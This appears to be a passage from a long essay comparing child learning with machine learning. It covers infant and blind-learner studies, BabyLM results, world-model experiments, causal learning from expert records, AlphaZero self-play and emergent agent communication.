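A child who cannot walk can still control what she looks at, ask for a toy and complain if she gets the wrong one. Anderson and colleagues describe an experiment that separates this kind of control from walking. Children aged four to six learned where several objects were in a large room and later had to find them. During the learning phase, some walked from object to object by themselves, and some walked behind an experimenter. Others rode in a wheelchair, either telling the experimenter where to go or just going along. Choosing the route mattered more than walking for how well the children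 later found the objects.

| Learner | Walked | Steered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitten in a harness | Yes | Yes | Avoided the deep side |
| Kitten in a gondola | No | No | Did not avoid it |
| Kitten driving a go-cart | No | Yes | Could tell deep from shallow |
| Kitten watching toy cars | No | No | Could tell deep from shallow |
| Child walking alone | Yes | Yes | Found objects well |
| Child following an experimenter | Yes | No | Found them less well |
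| Child directing a wheelchair | No | Yes | Found objects well |
| Child riding along | No | No | Found them less well |
| Adult wearing prisms and controlling a wheelchair | No | Yes | Did not adapt |

The adults in the last row took part in another of Held's experiments, in which they had to correct their walking direction while prisms shifted their view. They managed it only if they had practised by walking. This makes sense because they were recalibrating their own steps, whereas the children only had to remember where things were. Bermejo and colleagues argue that "active" and "passive" lump together several things that can occur separately, such as starting a movement, controlling it and monitoring its results.

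By asking questions, a child can control what information it gets with hardly any movement. In a 2007 analysis of recordings of four American children, Michelle Chouinard found that they asked adults about a hundred questions an hour, most of them for information. Pretraining has no equivalent, since a network cannot ask for the next document to explain the last one. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay on why people need less data than neural networks, doubts that this kind of control explains much of the difference. It notes that children often choose to watch the same video hundreds of times, which seems a poor way to gather information. But a child may get something different from the tenth viewing, and asking about something puzzling is probably a better use of that control than watching again.

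### What people born blind know about colour

People born blind can move, touch and ask, but they have never seen a colour. They must learn about colours from other people or by inference. In 2019 Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny asked 20 adults born blind and two groups of sighted adults to sort animals by appearance. The blind and sighted participants largely agreed about size, shape and skin texture, but agreed much less about colour.

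This pattern would be odd if blind people learned what animals look like by remembering descriptions, because sighted people found colour the easiest feature to describe. The researchers concluded that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from other things they know about it, such as what kind of animal it is and where it lives. For example, someone who knows that a bat is a mammal can infer that it has fur, but it is harder to infer that a flamingo is pink.

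In 2021 Bedny's group reported a similar result for everyday objects. Blind people were less likely than sighted people to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red. But both groups judged that two bananas, or two stop signs, are more likely to share a colour than two cars are, and gave similar explanations. They also made similar predictions about objects the researchers had invented. The blind participants knew more about how colour works, and why it matters for some things and not others, than about the colours of particular objects. This may be because sighted people have little reason to tell anyone that a banana is yellow. Lupyan and colleagues recommend a review by Bedny's group that compares blind people's knowledge of appearance with what language models learn about it from text.

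Blind people still connect words to the world through their own bodies. In the 1980s Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described a blind girl, Kelli, who used "look" to mean exploring with her hands. When they told her to look up, she raised her hands, while sighted children wearing blindfolds tilted their heads. She had learned the word from sighted people and adapted it to what she could do. Knowledge about colour can spread through language, but these studies of blind people cannot show what a learner with no senses at all would understand from language. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* argues that if the quantity of sensory input were critical, deaf and blind people could not have the normal reasoning ability they often have. That is a good argument against focusing on the quantity of input, but blind people still get a lot of information from touch and hearing.

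Helen Keller is the most famous person to have lacked both sight and hearing. She lost both to an illness at 19 months, when most children understand many words and say a few. She communicated with her family through dozens of gestures until 1887, when she was six and Anne Sullivan arrived and began to spell words into her hand. Keller learned quickly and later graduated from college. Her case shows how much a person can learn through touch and a language conveyed by touch. It is weak evidence about learning without a body, because she spent her days handling things and nobody knows how much she owed to her first 19 months. She later wrote that she had not known she existed before Sullivan came, but she was describing early childhood from memory, using a language she did not have at the time.

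### Live teachers, recordings and overheard speech

Culture may be hard to absorb passively. In an experiment that Patricia Kuhl, Feng-Ming Tsao and Huei-Mei Liu reported in 2003, Mandarin speakers read to and played with 16 nine-month-old American babies in twelve 25-minute sessions over four weeks. Another 16 babies had similar sessions in English. The researchers then tested whether the babies would turn their heads when one Mandarin consonant changed to another that English speakers find hard to distinguish from it. The Mandarin group was right about 66 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for the English group, and did about as well as babies in Taiwan. Further groups that got the same Mandarin material from a DVD or a sound recording showed no learning that the test could detect.

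A live speaker can respond to a baby, but is also more interesting than a screen, and the babies in the experiment paid more attention to the live speakers. In 2014, Sarah Roseberry, Kathy Hirsh-Pasek and Roberta Golinkoff separated responsiveness from interest by teaching new verbs to 36 toddlers aged 24 to 30 months. Some met the teacher in person, some talked with her by video call, and some watched a recording of her call with another child. The toddlers learned from the live lesson and the video call but not from the recording, so they could learn from a screen when the person on it responded.

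The responsive person doesn't have to be a teacher, either. In 2018 Sarah Roseberry Lytle, Adrian Garcia-Sierra and Kuhl let nine-month-olds start Mandarin videos by touching a screen. Babies who did this alongside another baby showed brain activity suggesting they had learned the sounds, while babies who did it alone did not. The other baby knew no Mandarin, so its company probably helped by keeping the learner interested or alert.

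However, children can also learn from speech addressed to other people. Nameera Akhtar and colleagues found in 2001 that two-year-olds learned a new word about as well when they overheard an adult using it with someone else as when the adult spoke to them. Children in some societies have to rely on overheard speech much more than American children do. Marisa Casillas, Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson recorded ten children under three in a Tseltal Mayan village in Mexico, and estimated that people spoke directly to each child for less than four minutes an hour. The children still began to babble, say words and combine them at about the usual ages.

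But meeting early milestones doesn't show that overheard speech teaches as much as conversation. Laura Shneidman and Susan Goldin-Meadow studied children in another Mayan community, in Yucatán, where much of what children hear is also meant for others. How much adults said directly to a child predicted the child's later vocabulary, but how much the child overheard did not. The study included few families, so other differences between them could explain the result. The recordings of the Tseltal children also leave out what the children were doing while they listened. A toddler who follows a conversation about a missing hen can see the people searching, join in, and find out where the hen was.

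Overhearing is probably the closest human equivalent of pretraining, in which a language model learns from text that people wrote for one another. These experiments suggest that children can learn words by overhearing, but learn them more easily from someone who responds. None of the experiments tested reasoning, so they don't show that a ten-year-old needs responses from the author to learn from a geometry book.

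### Copying useless steps

Sutton's denial that infants learn by imitation is hard to reconcile with what slightly older children do. In 2005 Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and children aged three and four how to get a reward out of a box. The demonstration included a useless step, poking a stick into a hole in the top. When the box was opaque, both species copied the whole routine. When it was transparent and they could see that the poking did nothing, the chimpanzees tended to leave it out, but the children still copied it. Derek Lyons and colleagues later found that children copied useless steps even after being trained to spot silly actions and told to leave them out.

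On Henrich's view of culture, copying every step makes sense because learners often cannot tell which steps of a technique matter, even if it looks foolish with a transparent box. Children may also copy because they take the demonstration to be a lesson or a game with rules. Babies searching for the hidden toy may similarly think that a friendly adult is teaching them where it belongs. Anderson and colleagues cite an experiment in which babies made far fewer mistakes about the new hiding place when the adult avoided communicating with them.

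The habit of copying useless steps varies with upbringing. In 2015 Richard Berl and Barry Hewlett reported that Aka children, who grow up among foragers in the Congo Basin and get little direct instruction, copied far fewer of these steps than Western children do. Children's copying also depends on circumstances. György Gergely and colleagues had 14-month-olds watch a woman switch on a lamp with her forehead. When her hands were free, 69 percent copied her, but when she was holding a blanket round herself, only 21 percent did, as if they realised that she had no better option. Other researchers have proposed simpler explanations, such as that the blanket distracted the babies. Most of the babies also tried the lamp with their hands and found that it worked, a check that someone reading a written instruction can make only by acting on it.

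## Experiments on models trained on text

During pretraining, a language model has even less control over its input than a kitten carried in a gondola, which can still turn its head. The model receives only text. Researchers can choose exactly what text it gets, which they cannot do with a child, so they can test how much a learner acquires from language alone.

### Words heard and words read

*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) cites an estimate that a 13-year-old may have heard about 100 million words. That is about 21,000 words a day, and at that rate a four-year-old would have heard roughly 31 million. Meta trained Llama 3, a 2024 model, on about 15 trillion tokens. An English token averages about three quarters of a word, so this is about 11 trillion words. That is about 110,000 times as many words as the 13-year-old has heard and 360,000 times as many as the four-year-old has. Someone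 reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need more than 250,000 years to read them all.

The ratio has grown quickly. The organisers of BabyLM, a competition for models trained on small amounts of text, put it at well over 10,000 to one for Chinchilla, a 2022 model. Alibaba reported training Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens in 2025, which gives a ratio of about 270,000 to one for the 13-year-old. The developers of the strongest models rarely publish how much text they use. Some families talk several times as much as others, but that makes little difference to a ratio this large.

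In 2024 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that a count of words leaves out most of what a child takes in. He assumed that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and that the two optic nerves together have two million fibres, each carrying ten bytes a second, which comes to about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes. He assumed that the largest language models are trained on 10¹³ tokens of two bytes each, and concluded that the child had received about 50 times as much data.

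The ten-byte figure is the least certain of these, and LeCun used one byte instead in later talks. The estimate also treats every byte as equally useful, although a child may look at the same wall for an hour. The next table compares estimates under several assumptions with the size of Llama 3's training text, about 6 × 10¹³ bytes at four bytes per token.

| Assumption about the child's eyes | Bytes by age four | Compared with Llama 3's text |
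|---|---|---|
| Ten bytes per fibre per second | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 19 times as much |
| One byte per fibre per second | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ | Twice as much |
| Ten bytes, but only 1 percent of them new | 1.2 × 10¹³ | A fifth as much |
| The data rate of a poor video call | 4.8 × 10¹² | A twelfth as much |

The last row uses Rothschild's figure of 2.5 megabytes for thirty seconds of video. Text is repetitive too, and ordinary compression software shrinks it to perhaps a third of its size, which would raise the last two ratios to about a half and a quarter. So the child may have received far more data than the model or somewhat less, depending on what counts as new. LeCun is right that children get much information that is not in words, but the reasoning of people born blind shows that the amount of visual data cannot explain why children need so few words.

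### Models limited to a child's word count

BabyLM's organisers ask entrants to train a language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. Since 2025 they have also limited how many times a model may go through the same text, currently to ten. The corpus they supply is only partly what a child hears. It includes 29 million words of transcribed speech to children, and another 41 million from children's stories and a simplified Wikipedia.

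The competition's main grammar test uses pairs of sentences such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks", and checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical one. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some entrants did about as well on this test as a Llama model with 70 billion weights. But all the entrants did worse than people on a set of language tasks that includes judging whether one sentence follows from another. Charpentier and colleagues also found that their small models could not reliably learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt. Earlier research suggests that the circuits needed for this develop only after a model has seen 2.5 to 5 billion tokens.

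A year later the pattern was much the same. In September 2026, the best English entry on the leaderboard chose the grammatical sentence 80.75 percent of the time, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026). The same paper describes a French model that reached 86 percent on a similar test in French. Scores for world knowledge were far lower. The world knowledge test checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to a plausible statement than to an implausible one in a given context, such as where an object is after someone moves it. The top score among models trained on 100 million words was 59.5 percent, where guessing gives 50. Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil (2026) achieved it in *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, using a network with a separate mechanism for the relations between words.

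A 13-year-old who has heard the same number of words would find most of the world-knowledge questions easy. The child therefore has something these models lack, but the comparison does not show what. It could be seeing and acting in the world, a brain that evolution has prepared, a better way of learning, or conversation suited to what the child already knows.

The organisers tested a version of the last possibility in 2025, when they let entrants train with feedback from a larger language model. In the winning entry, the small model completed stories and a Llama model scored them for coherence, readability and creativity. The small model averaged 54 percent on the language tasks, compared with 63 percent for the organisers' own best model, which was trained only on text. This is weak evidence against the value of interaction, because scores out of ten from a language model are a poor substitute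 for the responses of a parent who can see what the child is looking at.

Real conversation with children contains even less about the world than the BabyLM corpus does. Feng, Tan and Frank (2026), in *Baby Scale*, trained models on transcripts from cameras that children in 20 English-speaking families wore on their heads. One model averaged 55 percent on a grammar test when trained on a single family's transcripts, and 67 percent when trained on all 20 families' transcripts, which contain 2.8 million tokens. On world knowledge it scored 50 percent in both cases, the same as guessing. The researchers had removed every question with a word that did not appear in the recordings, so unfamiliar vocabulary cannot be the reason.

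As the amount of text increased, models trained on dialogues written by GPT-4 improved more on meaning and world knowledge than models trained on transcripts of parents talking with children. This is probably because parents seldom describe what they and the child can both see, while invented dialogues have to put the scene into words. The transcripts still reflected something about how children learn, since the words that models trained on them predicted more accurately tended to be those that children said earlier.

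### Learning from a camera on a child's head

The same cameras recorded what the children saw. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video from one child, pairing each remark with what was in view. The network learned to give a remark and an image similar internal codes if they matched and different codes if they didn't. In a test with four pictures to choose from, it matched a word such as "ball" to the right one 62 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. A standard network trained on a vast number of captioned images from the internet was right only 67 percent of the time, because many of the pictures were ambiguous.

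In *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, Vong and Lake (2025) repeated the experiment with about 500 hours of video from three children and a larger set of words. Networks trained on each child's recordings scored 51, 49 and 43 percent. In the recordings behind the lowest score, the parents often talked to each other about things out of view. This fits the finding that children learn more words from speech directed at them, and suggests that this may be partly because such speech is more often about what they can see.

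These networks learned without moving anything or asking for anything, so a learner can connect common nouns to objects by watching and listening. The result is stronger evidence about what the recordings contain than about how children learn from them. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) cites Bowers's objection that the differences between such training and a child's learning undermine any conclusion about the mind. Vong and Lake's networks, for instance, could go through the same recordings up to 100 times. This is a good objection to treating the networks as models of a child, but it doesn't undermine the narrower conclusion about what the recordings contain.

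*Visual Grounding Helps Learn Word Meanings in Low-Data Regimes* (2023) found that networks learned some aspects of word meaning more efficiently from text with images than from text alone, but that networks trained only on text caught up or did better once they had enough of it. Very large amounts of text may therefore make up for something children get from sight.

A more ambitious experiment left out words altogether. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained on 868 hours of video from 34 children, about three months of waking life. The network received one full frame and a tenth of another from a fraction of a second later, and had to fill in the rest of the second frame. To do this well, it had to infer from a few patches how everything in the scene had moved.

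The researchers then shifted one small patch of a picture, for example on the side of a cup, and checked what else the network predicted would move. Whatever moved with the patch was probably part of the same object. With procedures like this, the network picked out objects about as well as several programs trained on pictures with labelled objects. It also identified which of two points was further away with over 90 percent accuracy. On a test of what happens when a hand pushes, lifts or separates objects, it was right almost every time. It did similarly well on most tasks after training on 132 hours of recordings from a single child, even when it saw them only once, in roughly the order they were made.

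The test with the hand was fairly easy. The researchers showed the network where the hand would end up, and counted a prediction as correct if it was closer to the true outcome than the starting picture was. The network also cannot remember an object that goes out of sight. The researchers supplied the procedures for querying it, which they liken to circuits that evolution might have built into the brain. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that a passive learner can learn a lot about how objects move from a realistic amount of video. A different network trained on the same video did much worse, so the design of the learner mattered as well as its experience. Although the network learned passively, the video may have been informative partly because the child who wore the camera chose where to go and what to pick up.

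### How much of the senses is in text

People often write about what they taste and hear, so a language model could learn about these sensations from text. Raja Marjieh, Thomas Griffiths and colleagues (2024) asked several GPT models to rate how similar pairs of sensations are. The pairs came from six areas, including colour, pitch, loudness and taste. The researchers presented them as text, using web colour codes for the colours. The models' ratings correlated with people's in all six areas. When the researchers placed colours rated as similar close together, they recovered the colour wheel, in which violet sits next to red although the two are at opposite ends of the rainbow. GPT-4 had also trained on images, but this did not give it a particular advantage with visual material.

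Text thus preserves much of the structure of the senses, meaning which sensations resemble which. This agrees with how much people born blind know about colour. But text doesn't preserve everything about the senses. Qihui Xu and colleagues (2025) compared language models with people on about 4,400 words. Volunteers had rated each word on many scales, such as how pleasant it is, how much people experience it by hearing, and how much they experience it through the foot and leg. The models' ratings were closest to people's on scales that don't concern the senses or the body, less close on sensory scales, and least close on scales for movement. Models trained on images as well as text matched people's ratings more closely on the visual scales.

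These two findings are compatible because they concern different tasks. A model can learn from many descriptions that orange is closer to red than to green, but few people write down how much of their knowledge of staircases comes from using their legs. Xu's result is also more about concepts than reasoning. Someone who misjudges how much the legs contribute to the idea of a staircase may still correctly infer that a wheelchair user will need the lift. The models in both studies date from 2024 or earlier.

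Some evidence suggests that the gap also affects answers about the world. In *The role of language in human and machine intelligence*, a 2025 symposium by Lupyan, Zettersten and colleagues, Anna Ivanova reported that language models were consistently weaker on physical and spatial knowledge than on social knowledge. The models easily distinguished possible events from impossible ones but were less reliable at judging which of two possible events was more likely. At the same symposium, Sean Trott described work from 2023 in which language models showed some sensitivity to characters' mistaken beliefs, though less than most people.

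### Board games, taxi rides and planets

A model can give correct answers about a situation without keeping track of the situation itself. To test whether models do keep track, researchers have trained small networks on text about worlds simple enough to check.

Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) used Othello, a game in which players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares and turn over each other's discs. They trained a network on lists of moves, such as "E3, D3, C5", to predict the next move. The lists did not describe the board, but the network learned to predict a legal move nearly every time, including in games that were not in its training data. The researchers trained a second, much smaller network to predict from the first network's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty. The second network was wrong on 1.7 percent of squares, compared with about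 26 percent when it used the activity of a network that had not been trained on the game.

The Othello network might have contained this information without using it, so Li and colleagues altered its internal activity to flip one disc in the board it represented. The network's predictions changed to moves that would be legal on the altered board, strong evidence that it used a representation of the board to choose its moves. In 2024 Adam Karvonen reported a similar result for a chess network, and he could also roughly estimate the players' skill from its activity.

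To count as a model of the world, such a representation must still work when the task changes. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained networks on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The networks nearly always produced a possible next turn, but when the researchers reconstructed a street map from the networks' answers, it included roads that don't exist, some of which passed over others. When the researchers closed 1 percent of the streets, accuracy fell from nearly 100 percent to 67 percent, although a driver with an accurate map would have found a way round.

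In a more direct test in 2025, Vafa and colleagues trained a network on the paths of planets in many artificial solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions very well. Anyone who understood those paths as Newton did could also calculate how strongly the star pulls on each planet. The researchers trained the network a little further to predict this force, then looked for the formula that best described its answers. The formula made no physical sense, and it changed from one sample of solar systems to another. The network seems to have learned rules of thumb for predicting positions rather than Newton's law of gravity.

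So next-token prediction can lead a network to represent the state of its world, but does not guarantee that it will learn the laws that govern it. However, each of these networks was trained on one narrow kind of data, while general language models are also trained on physics textbooks, which state Newton's law outright.

Language models seem to need more text than a child hears to track a situation described in ordinary language. In one BabyLM test, the model reads a description of some boxes and the objects someone puts in or takes out, then chooses what a given box contains at the end. The 2025 version had five options, so guessing would score 20 percent. The main 2026 models of Brasoveanu and colleagues scored about 21 percent, although one repeat training run reached 34 percent for no clear reason. Much larger models could already do such tasks in 2023, when Najoung Kim and Sebastian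 Schuster found that those also trained on a lot of computer code did best. Code may help because programs constantly store, move and delete data.

### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

The argument from action holds that reasoning about causes depends on information that a learner gets by acting. Suppose two quantities, D and E, always rise and fall together. D may drive E, or a third quantity, C, may drive both. Watching D and E will not tell these possibilities apart, but changing D by hand will, because E will follow only if D drives it. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, asked whether a learner could acquire this skill from records of someone else using it. Their main experiment had five steps:

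1. The researchers generated thousands of small systems, each with five quantities, A to E, and random causal links between them.
2. An expert program set each quantity in turn and observed the effects on the others. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and used what it had discovered to choose the best quantity to set.
3. A neural network trained on records of this, learning to predict the expert's next action. It took no actions of its own.
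4. In all the training systems, the researchers made sure that D never affected E, even indirectly.
5. They then let the network act for itself on new systems in which E depended mainly on D.

The network set each quantity in turn, found the link from D to E, and used it to get close to the best possible result. It could not have memorised that link, because the link was absent from its training data. Its choices matched the expert's more closely than they matched those of simpler rules, such as repeating whatever had given E its highest value so far or relying on correlations. In a version with ten quantities, where a signal marked the five that mattered, it learned to test just those five, even in combinations that were new to it.

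Lampinen and colleagues then tested Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text. They described a game with objects that differed in colour, shape and texture, where one secret feature determined which object earned a reward. The model could change an object to make it the only red one, for instance, and then check whether choosing it earned the reward. The prompt contained four worked examples in which the secret feature was always one of two, such as colour or shape. Chinchilla could then discover by experiment that the secret feature was the third, texture, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

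These successes depended on several conditions. The learner had to be able to act when it was tested, because earlier reading could not reveal the links in a new system. The records had to include a competent expert's interventions and their results. The systems were small and had no loops, and the network had as many records as it could use. The researchers also selected the examples for Chinchilla by how well they worked on the two familiar features. Lampinen and colleagues do not claim that passive learning is as good as active learning, and they expect models to experiment more reliably if they also train by acting.

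Even with these conditions, the experiment refutes the strongest form of the argument from action, which is that a learner must act during training to reason about causes. The actions can be someone else's, as long as the learner gets a record of them. The internet is full of such records, including scientific papers and accounts of people trying to fix a computer.

### A plant pot and a machine that lights up

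In *Imitation versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) expected text to help much less when a problem has no familiar solution. They regard language models as a cultural technology that passes on what people already know, and they looked for tasks where this would not be enough.

In one task, a person wants to hold a cup of hot coffee but has no cardboard sleeve. The choices are a coffee lid, a plant pot and a succulent. People associate the lid with a sleeve, but only the pot would protect the hand. Children aged three to seven chose the useful object in 85 percent of such problems, and adults in 96 percent. When asked instead which object goes best with the sleeve, both groups usually chose the lid. The language models tested, which included GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude, were almost as good as people at identifying what goes together, but much worse at finding a substitute.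 They tended to choose the lid for both questions.

The other task used a machine that lights up and plays music when certain blocks are on it. Some machines need only one block of the right kind, while others need two together. Children as young as four experimented with the blocks and figured out how the machine worked. The researchers gave several language models a written account of what the children had tried and seen, and the models had trouble drawing the right conclusions. But this version did not meet Lampinen's main condition, because the models could not choose their own tests.

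Both results are now mainly of historical interest. In a later version of the paper, GPT-4 chose the useful object about 76 percent of the time, not far below the children, although it was trained in much the same way as the weaker models. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that finding new uses for objects requires contact with them. A fair retest on today's models would need new objects, since the paper and its examples are on the internet and may be in their training text.

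Anthony GX-Chen and colleagues (2025) retested causal discovery with language models that chose for themselves which objects to put on the machine. The models reliably worked out machines that needed only one object of the right kind, but often went wrong on machines that needed two, even when their own tests had produced enough evidence. Adults have the same bias, while young children are more willing to consider the unusual two-object rule. The models therefore made mistakes like those of the people who wrote their training text, as one would expect if they learned their habits of reasoning, including the bad ones, from culture. Developers have since released several generations of models, so the size of the bias may well have changed.

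### Fluency and thought

In *Language Is Not All You Need*, an essay in the journal Daedalus, Tenenbaum (2026) argues that people are too easily impressed by fluent language, whether it comes from machines or from other people. The essay relies on a distinction between formal and functional linguistic competence. Formal competence is knowing the rules and patterns of a language. Functional competence is using language to do things that also require other abilities, such as following a causal argument or understanding what someone wants.

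Small language models are good at formal language skills such as grammar. Even GPT-2, from 2019, predicts activity in the brain's language areas and which words will slow a reader down. In the BabyLM results, models scored about 80 percent on grammar but below 60 percent on world knowledge. In people, aphasia can remove formal language skills and leave much of the ability to reason, so it is plausible that the two are separable in machines as well.

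It is less clear that the split persists in models trained on trillions of words. Tenenbaum's evidence that it does is that their abilities are very uneven. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 got a perfect score on a hard mathematics contest for American high-school students, but less than 75 percent on one for eight- and nine-year-olds. Children's abilities don't develop this way. But contests for young children often rely on pictures, so the model may have had trouble interpreting the pictures rather than solving the problems, and OpenAI has since replaced that model. A perfect score on the harder contest is also hard to attribute to fluency alone.

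Tenenbaum's own proposal starts from what infants and mice can do without language. In this view, a mind begins with the ability to build small models of its surroundings and imagine what would happen in them, and language later makes that ability far more powerful. He and his colleagues have built programs based on this idea. In one experiment, people read descriptions of red and yellow blocks stacked on a table and judged whether mostly red or mostly yellow blocks would fall off if someone bumped the table. A language model translated each description into computer code, and a physics simulator ran the code several times with small variations. The simulations predicted people's judgements almost as well as they had when both people and the simulator worked from pictures. In contrast, Luca Schulze Buschoff and colleagues found in 2025 that language models with vision did not match people's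 judgements about whether a stack of blocks would stay up.

These experiments measure agreement with people, who are sometimes wrong, so a model could do badly on them and still predict correctly which towers will fall. The program with the simulator also had a large advantage because researchers had written the laws of physics into it. Its success makes it more plausible that people simulate scenes in their heads, but it doesn't rule out that a network could learn to do the same from text. The program also needed text, since it could turn "a tall stack of red blocks" into code only because its language model had been trained on a great deal of human writing about stacks, tables and programming.

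## Models that learn by trial or from artificial data

Some systems have learned without any human writing, by playing games against themselves or by trying to complete tasks together. They are closer to a learner without culture than any child or ape, because their makers know exactly what they were given.

### Go and chess from the rules alone

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), no scientist had found rules of thumb that worked for Go, so a program had to learn the game from data. One of AlphaGo's networks first learned to predict the next move in about 30 million positions from games between strong human players, then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself.

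Its successor of 2017, AlphaGo Zero, skipped the human games. It started with random weights and the rules, and learned in a loop:

1. The network looks at a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win.
2. A search program uses these outputs to try many continuations, and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice.
3. The program plays a whole game against itself in this way, and the rules decide the winner.
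4. Training shifts the network's move probabilities towards the search's choices, and its estimates towards the actual results.

A better network makes the next search better. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had played Lee. DeepMind also trained a similar network only to imitate human players. The imitator was stronger at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught player became stronger within a day. This shows that self-play beats pure imitation at Go, but not that human games are a bad place to start.

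AlphaZero then used almost the same method for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. In a 1,000-game chess match against Stockfish, a leading chess program, it won 155 games and lost six, DeepMind reported in 2018. It won despite examining far fewer positions. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) gives its speed as 80,000 positions a second, against Stockfish's 70 million.

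These programs developed differently from human players. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard corner sequences and later replaced some of them with its own. It was slow to master ladders, chases across the board that people learn in their first lessons. Self-play can also leave strange gaps in a program's skill. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a program of the same kind, by slowly surrounding a ring of its stones, exploiting a weakness that another program had found.

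Board games suit this kind of learning unusually well. Because the rules are exact, a computer can play millions of games quickly and simulate every move correctly. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in training, which would take a person playing ten a day about 12,000 years. The program plays against itself, so its opponent is always at the right level. Most importantly, even when two players move at random in Go, one of them wins, so the program has something to learn from in its first game. Mathematics also has exact rules and answers that can be clearly judged, but as Patel argued about Olympiad problems, a model that started from nothing would have no successes to learn from. Most everyday problems have neither exact rules nor a clear measure of success.

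AlphaZero is strong evidence that planning several moves ahead does not require human examples. It is much weaker evidence about abilities whose rules nobody can write down. A person who needed as many games as AlphaZero to learn would have to copy other players to reach its level in one lifetime.

### Signals that agents invent

Agents trained without human language can develop signals if they depend on one another. In *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, Mordatch and Abbeel (2017) put agents on a flat simulated surface with coloured landmarks. At every step, an agent could move, direct its gaze and send a symbol that all the others received. The symbols meant nothing at first. The agents shared one reward, and some had goals that another agent had to carry out. After training, they had a symbol for each colour and each type of action, and they sent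 these in sequences such as "go to, green". When they could not send symbols, they pointed things out or guided one another.

Mordatch and Abbeel call this code compositional because the meaning of a message depends on the meanings of its parts and how they are combined. Ten symbols for actions and ten for colours are enough for 100 instructions. A listener that has learned "go to" and "blue" can follow "go to, blue" the first time it receives that message.

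The researchers did a lot to produce this result. They penalized the agents for each symbol they sent and rewarded them for using symbols that were already common. All the agents were copies of one network. The training program could also calculate how a small change in a message would alter the outcome, which no animal can do.

*Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (2017) shows how much such arrangements matter, since a larger vocabulary made the agents' code less like a language. One agent had to find out two features, such as colour and shape, of one of 64 possible objects, which only the other agent could see. When the answering agent had 64 symbols, the pair succeeded with every object they had practised on but with only 25.6 percent of new ones. When it had four symbols and no memory of its own earlier answers, it had to use each symbol consistently, and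 the pair succeeded with 74.4 percent of new objects.

In *Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model* (2020), artificial agents developed more language-like codes when they passed them from one generation to the next, in something like a small culture. Each new generation learns from the previous generation's messages before playing the communication game. Compositional codes are quicker to learn, so they tend to survive, and they also work better in cases the agents have not seen. The second group of children to learn Nicaraguan Sign Language likewise made it more systematic.

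The agents' signals are still far from a language. The agents in these experiments could name what one of them saw or say what another should do, but they could not ask why, deny a statement, describe past events or put one sentence inside another. In 2019, Rahma Chaabouni and colleagues found that agents used their longest messages for the most common inputs, whereas common words in human languages tend to be short.

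On LessWrong, Byrnes remarked that a language model trained from random weights, without any grammatical text, would never start to produce grammar. A commenter cited Mordatch and Abbeel's result and asked whether Byrnes expected a scaled-up version to fail to produce a shared grammatical language, which the commenter thought would be fairly easy to test. Byrnes answered that those agents had roughly nothing to do with language models. His point had been that language models learn by imitation, and that experiment involved none.

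Byrnes is right that a network trained only to predict text cannot pick up grammar from text that has none. But the commenter asked about a different kind of training, and Byrnes's answer does not settle that question. The smaller experiments suggest that adding agents and computing power would not be enough. The agents would also need tasks they could not do without grammar, such as reporting who took what from whom while the others were away.

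### Starting on patterns instead of text

If a language model learns partly from the structure of text, it might learn some of the same things from structured data with no meaning. To test this, researchers add a short stage before pretraining in which the model learns to predict sequences generated by a simple program. They often use nested brackets, because predicting these requires the model to track the order in which brackets were opened. After "( [", for example, the square bracket must close first.

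In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on sequences of brackets and then on looking up one item in a list of 30 pairs. These networks reached 98 percent accuracy on the lookup, compared with 10 percent for networks that had skipped the brackets. Larger models given a little similar artificial data, such as examples of sorting or removing duplicates, reached the same error as models without it, but with only 55 percent as much ordinary text, 67 percent as much code or 86 percent as much mathematics. In the small networks, shuffling the artificial sequences removed the benefit, so the benefit came from the order of the symbols.

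In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) first trained language models on sequences of grids. At each step, every cell in a grid changed according to the same rule, based only on its own state and its neighbours'. Each sequence had a new random rule, so a model could predict the next grid only by working out the rule from the earlier ones. After 164 million tokens of this training, models learned from ordinary text, mathematics or code up to 1.6 times as fast, and their perplexity was about 4 to 6 percent lower. A perplexity of 15 means that a model is as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely tokens, and a 6 percent reduction would bring that to about 14. The effect on reasoning varied. With 32 attempts at each school mathematics problem, success rose only from 36.6 to 37.9 percent. With four attempts at each of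 a broader set of tasks, it rose from 25.9 to 36.5 percent.

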